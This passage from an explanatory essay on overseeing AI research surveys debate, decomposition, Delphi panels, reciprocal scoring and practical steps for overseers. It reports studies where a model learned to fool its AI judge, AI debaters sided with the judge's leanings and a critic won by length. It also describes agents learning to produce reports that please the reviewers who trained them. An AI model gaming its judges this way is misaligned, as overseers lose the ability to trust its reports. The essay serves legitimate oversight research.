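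Bowkis and colleagues see two limits to splitting a judgement into parts. First, some of the parts will still be matters of judgement. For instance, part of a safety assessment is judging how much an experiment on a small model deliberately made to misbehave reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Second, splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in research.

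The other limit is that most methods for splitting questions assume that a chain of small correct steps leads to a correct conclusion, as in a proof. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, so the conclusion also depends on how they are combined. Fano and Macchia's calculation is already split into parts, yet continental drift goes from probable to very unlikely when the evidence from climates, fossils and rocks counts as one piece instead of three.

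A poor rule for combining the parts can also reject good answers. Liu and colleagues found that their stricter novelty rule rejected more than half of the ideas that researchers later published.

The method therefore seems most useful for finding a testable weak point. An overseer can rely more on one part's failure than on a total calculated from thirty successful parts.

### Debate between AI systems

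Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, and two colleagues proposed debate as a form of oversight in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge can recognise the right answer even if they could not have found it alone.

Debate does seem to help people judge whether claims are true. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, and asked them whether claims were true. After the judges questioned two debaters, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly assigned side, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower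 is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser, while always answering 50% would score 0.25.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. They made sure about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which is a large gain but still not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

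Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to repeat. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

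Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The rule would also be hard to apply to slow questions, because an overseer needs known answers to tell whether the critic judges better than she does. A backtest could supply some of those answers.

Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge awarding the marks. When the model worked alone, its marks kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. They then added a critic that received the share of the marks the solver did not. For example, if six of eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

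The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was impressed by length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though some good objections need more. They could tell the limit worked because they had the correct answers. On a question about research direction, an overseer would see the critic winning but wouldn't know whether its objections were sound.

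Some questions have no correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on 145 such questions, which were moral dilemmas and contested opinions. The debaters often chose the side they expected the judge to favour, even when they had given the opposite answer when asked neutrally. When they spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. The judge, another AI model, picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of who was arguing, so the arguments seem to have mattered less than the judge's existing leanings.

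Judgements about whether a result matters are partly of this kind, because they depend on what people value. An overseer who wants arguments for and against should withhold her opinion until she has heard them, and should have both sides write at the same time.

Debate works by bringing existing evidence to a judge who hasn't seen or understood it. In 1955, a debater arguing for the bacteria could have quoted Freedberg and Barron's warning about stains, which might have prompted somebody to look again. But debate could not have settled the question of continental drift in 1930, because the decisive evidence was on the sea floor and nobody had collected it yet.

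### Discussion among experts

Experts can also argue among themselves in a structured way, as in the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Participants write down their estimates and reasons anonymously, a coordinator circulates them, and everyone revises their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity keeps junior experts from deferring to a famous colleague. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods could improve the signal that AI agents learn from, but probably not by enough, because the experts still have the limits of human judgement.

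Two recent studies found little benefit from open discussion. In TASTE, safety researchers who talked in pairs came no closer to agreement overall. In the 2026 debate experiment, Carro and colleagues also had groups of two to four people discuss the question with a coordinator after reading the debate. Before the discussion 63.0% had the right answer, and afterwards 62.2% did. Combining independent verdicts, weighted by confidence, produced group answers that were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Neither study used Delphi's anonymous rounds, which might do better.

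Carro and colleagues also tested discussion among AI judges, after giving some of them a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who held the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while mistaken minority judges corrected themselves only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, correct minority judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of the panels of copies from 50.9% to 48.1%. Variety may not explain the whole difference, because the mixed panels also included other models and gave each judge an invented background.

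### Paying forecasters to predict another panel

A forecaster has little reason to think hard about a question if nobody will ever score her answer. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a way around this, called reciprocal scoring. Two panels of skilled forecasters consider the same question without talking to each other. Each forecaster's penalty depends on the other panel:

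penalty = (her forecast − the other panel's median forecast)²

A forecaster who believes that the other panel is capable and looking for the truth does best to look for it too, because she expects the panel to find it. Karger and his colleagues tried this scoring rule on questions whose answers became known, and forecasters did about as well with it as they did when outcomes determined their scores. The rule can also be used for questions that have no outcome, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it.

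But the rule also rewards a mistake that both panels share. Suppose a forecaster in 1955 has seen a silver-stained slide and puts the probability that bacteria cause most ulcers at 40%, but expects the other panel to say 2%. She expects a penalty of 0.38² ≈ 0.14 if she reports 40% and zero if she reports 2%, so the rule gives her an incentive to hide her most valuable information.

She could send her slide to both panels, which might raise the other median. Reciprocal scoring therefore works better when people share their evidence before they forecast. It would work worst if both panels were copies of one AI model, because they could predict each other almost perfectly without considering the question.

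### Reasons for hope

Bowkis and colleagues want agents to do well on tasks that nobody can score, but several more hopeful proposals start with tasks that people can score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes work that aims to raise a number, ordinary science and mathematics, and conceptual work that people must judge mostly by thinking about it. He expects that people can evaluate the first two reasonably well. He would automate safety research of those kinds first, then use a great deal of it to test methods for overseeing conceptual work, such as debate and studies of how training generalizes.

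This order is sensible, and the August 2026 results suggest that its early stages are practical. It is less clear whether following it can solve the whole problem. Thousands of experiments on debate would show in detail when debate works on questions with known answers, but somebody would still have to judge whether the remaining questions are similar enough for those results to apply. Carlsmith himself thinks people could plausibly fail to evaluate this research correctly, and he doubts that AI assistance could help an average online worker evaluate new work in string theory.

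Leike is optimistic because he thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are at alignment and that they trust to do the work, and he thinks they can still read and understand what a system at that level does. If it lacks research taste, they can let it try many things, keep the most interesting findings, and have it replicate those several times. Replication would remove results that are due to luck, but not an error in an assumption that every replication shares. Choosing the most interesting findings also takes some of the taste that the system lacks.

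A broader reason for hope is that scientists have solved a version of this problem. Research communities have repeatedly reached truths that none of their members could verify at the start, so finding a good answer does not require a judge who already knows it. Experiments explain only part of this success. Much also depends on people who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find, including their failures.

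Continental drift and ulcers both fit this argument, but they also show that it depends on decisive evidence. Opinion converged after that evidence arrived, which took decades. Peer review alone did much less, and referees rejected both Marshall's paper and Morley's. Designers of a community of AI scientists would want to copy the arrangements that led people to collect the missing evidence, but these are harder to build into a training procedure than a referee's score.

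Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that both sides could learn from. Researchers would choose questions that specialists can answer and outsiders can't, and give the outsiders various kinds of AI help. They would then compare the outsiders' answers with the specialists' to see which kind of help brings the outsiders closest to the truth. The test can't cover mistakes that specialists share, but a method that fails it is unlikely to work on harder questions.

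### What an overseer can do before the answer arrives

Suppose an AI scientist reports that a new model is safe, citing the ten studies from the calculation above as evidence. The overseer has no answer to check the report against, but she can arrange the work so that a mistake is more likely to be found.

She should record a dated probability for the conclusion and another for each assumption it depends on. Here, she would record a 91% chance that the model is safe and a 10% prior chance that test behaviour is a poor guide to real behaviour. The main question may never get a clear answer, so it helps to add a forecast that will get one. For example, she might put 15% on an outside group finding, within a year, a serious fault that none of the ten studies predicted. If that happens, she should reconsider both of the other figures.

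The conditions for reopening the question should be specific enough that a person with no stake in the conclusion can tell when they have been met. For example, "the model can tell tests from real use more than 70% of the time" is better than the vague "new evidence of risk" because a colleague can measure it and it bears directly on the shared assumption.

Part of the budget should go to people or systems that work from the opposite assumption. Reserving 10% of the effort for them takes little from the main line of work, and in the calculation a single study of the assumption was worth far more than ten extra studies that took it for granted. Their funding should last for a fixed period instead of depending on each quarter's results, because a minority line often looks bad early on. Nobody knows the right percentage, though one laboratory in ten looking for bacteria in 1955 would probably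 have been plenty.

Adding reviewers with different training is more useful than adding reviewers with the same training. A bacteriologist who worked on syphilis, for example, would have asked Palmer about his stain. Reviewers should give their verdicts separately before they talk, and the overseer should keep those verdicts, because discussion can persuade a correct minority to change its mind. The overseer can also keep a few reviewers out of the training process. If the reviewers whose opinions train the agent approve 95% of its reports and the others approve 70%, the agent has probably learned to produce reports that appeal to the reviewers who trained it.

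She can estimate roughly how many errors these reviewers miss by planting some herself. Suppose she hides 20 errors in a set of reports, and the reviewers find 12 of them (60%) along with 30 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reports contained about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 genuine errors, of which about 20 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because an agent trained on human approval will have learned not to make the errors that people find easily.
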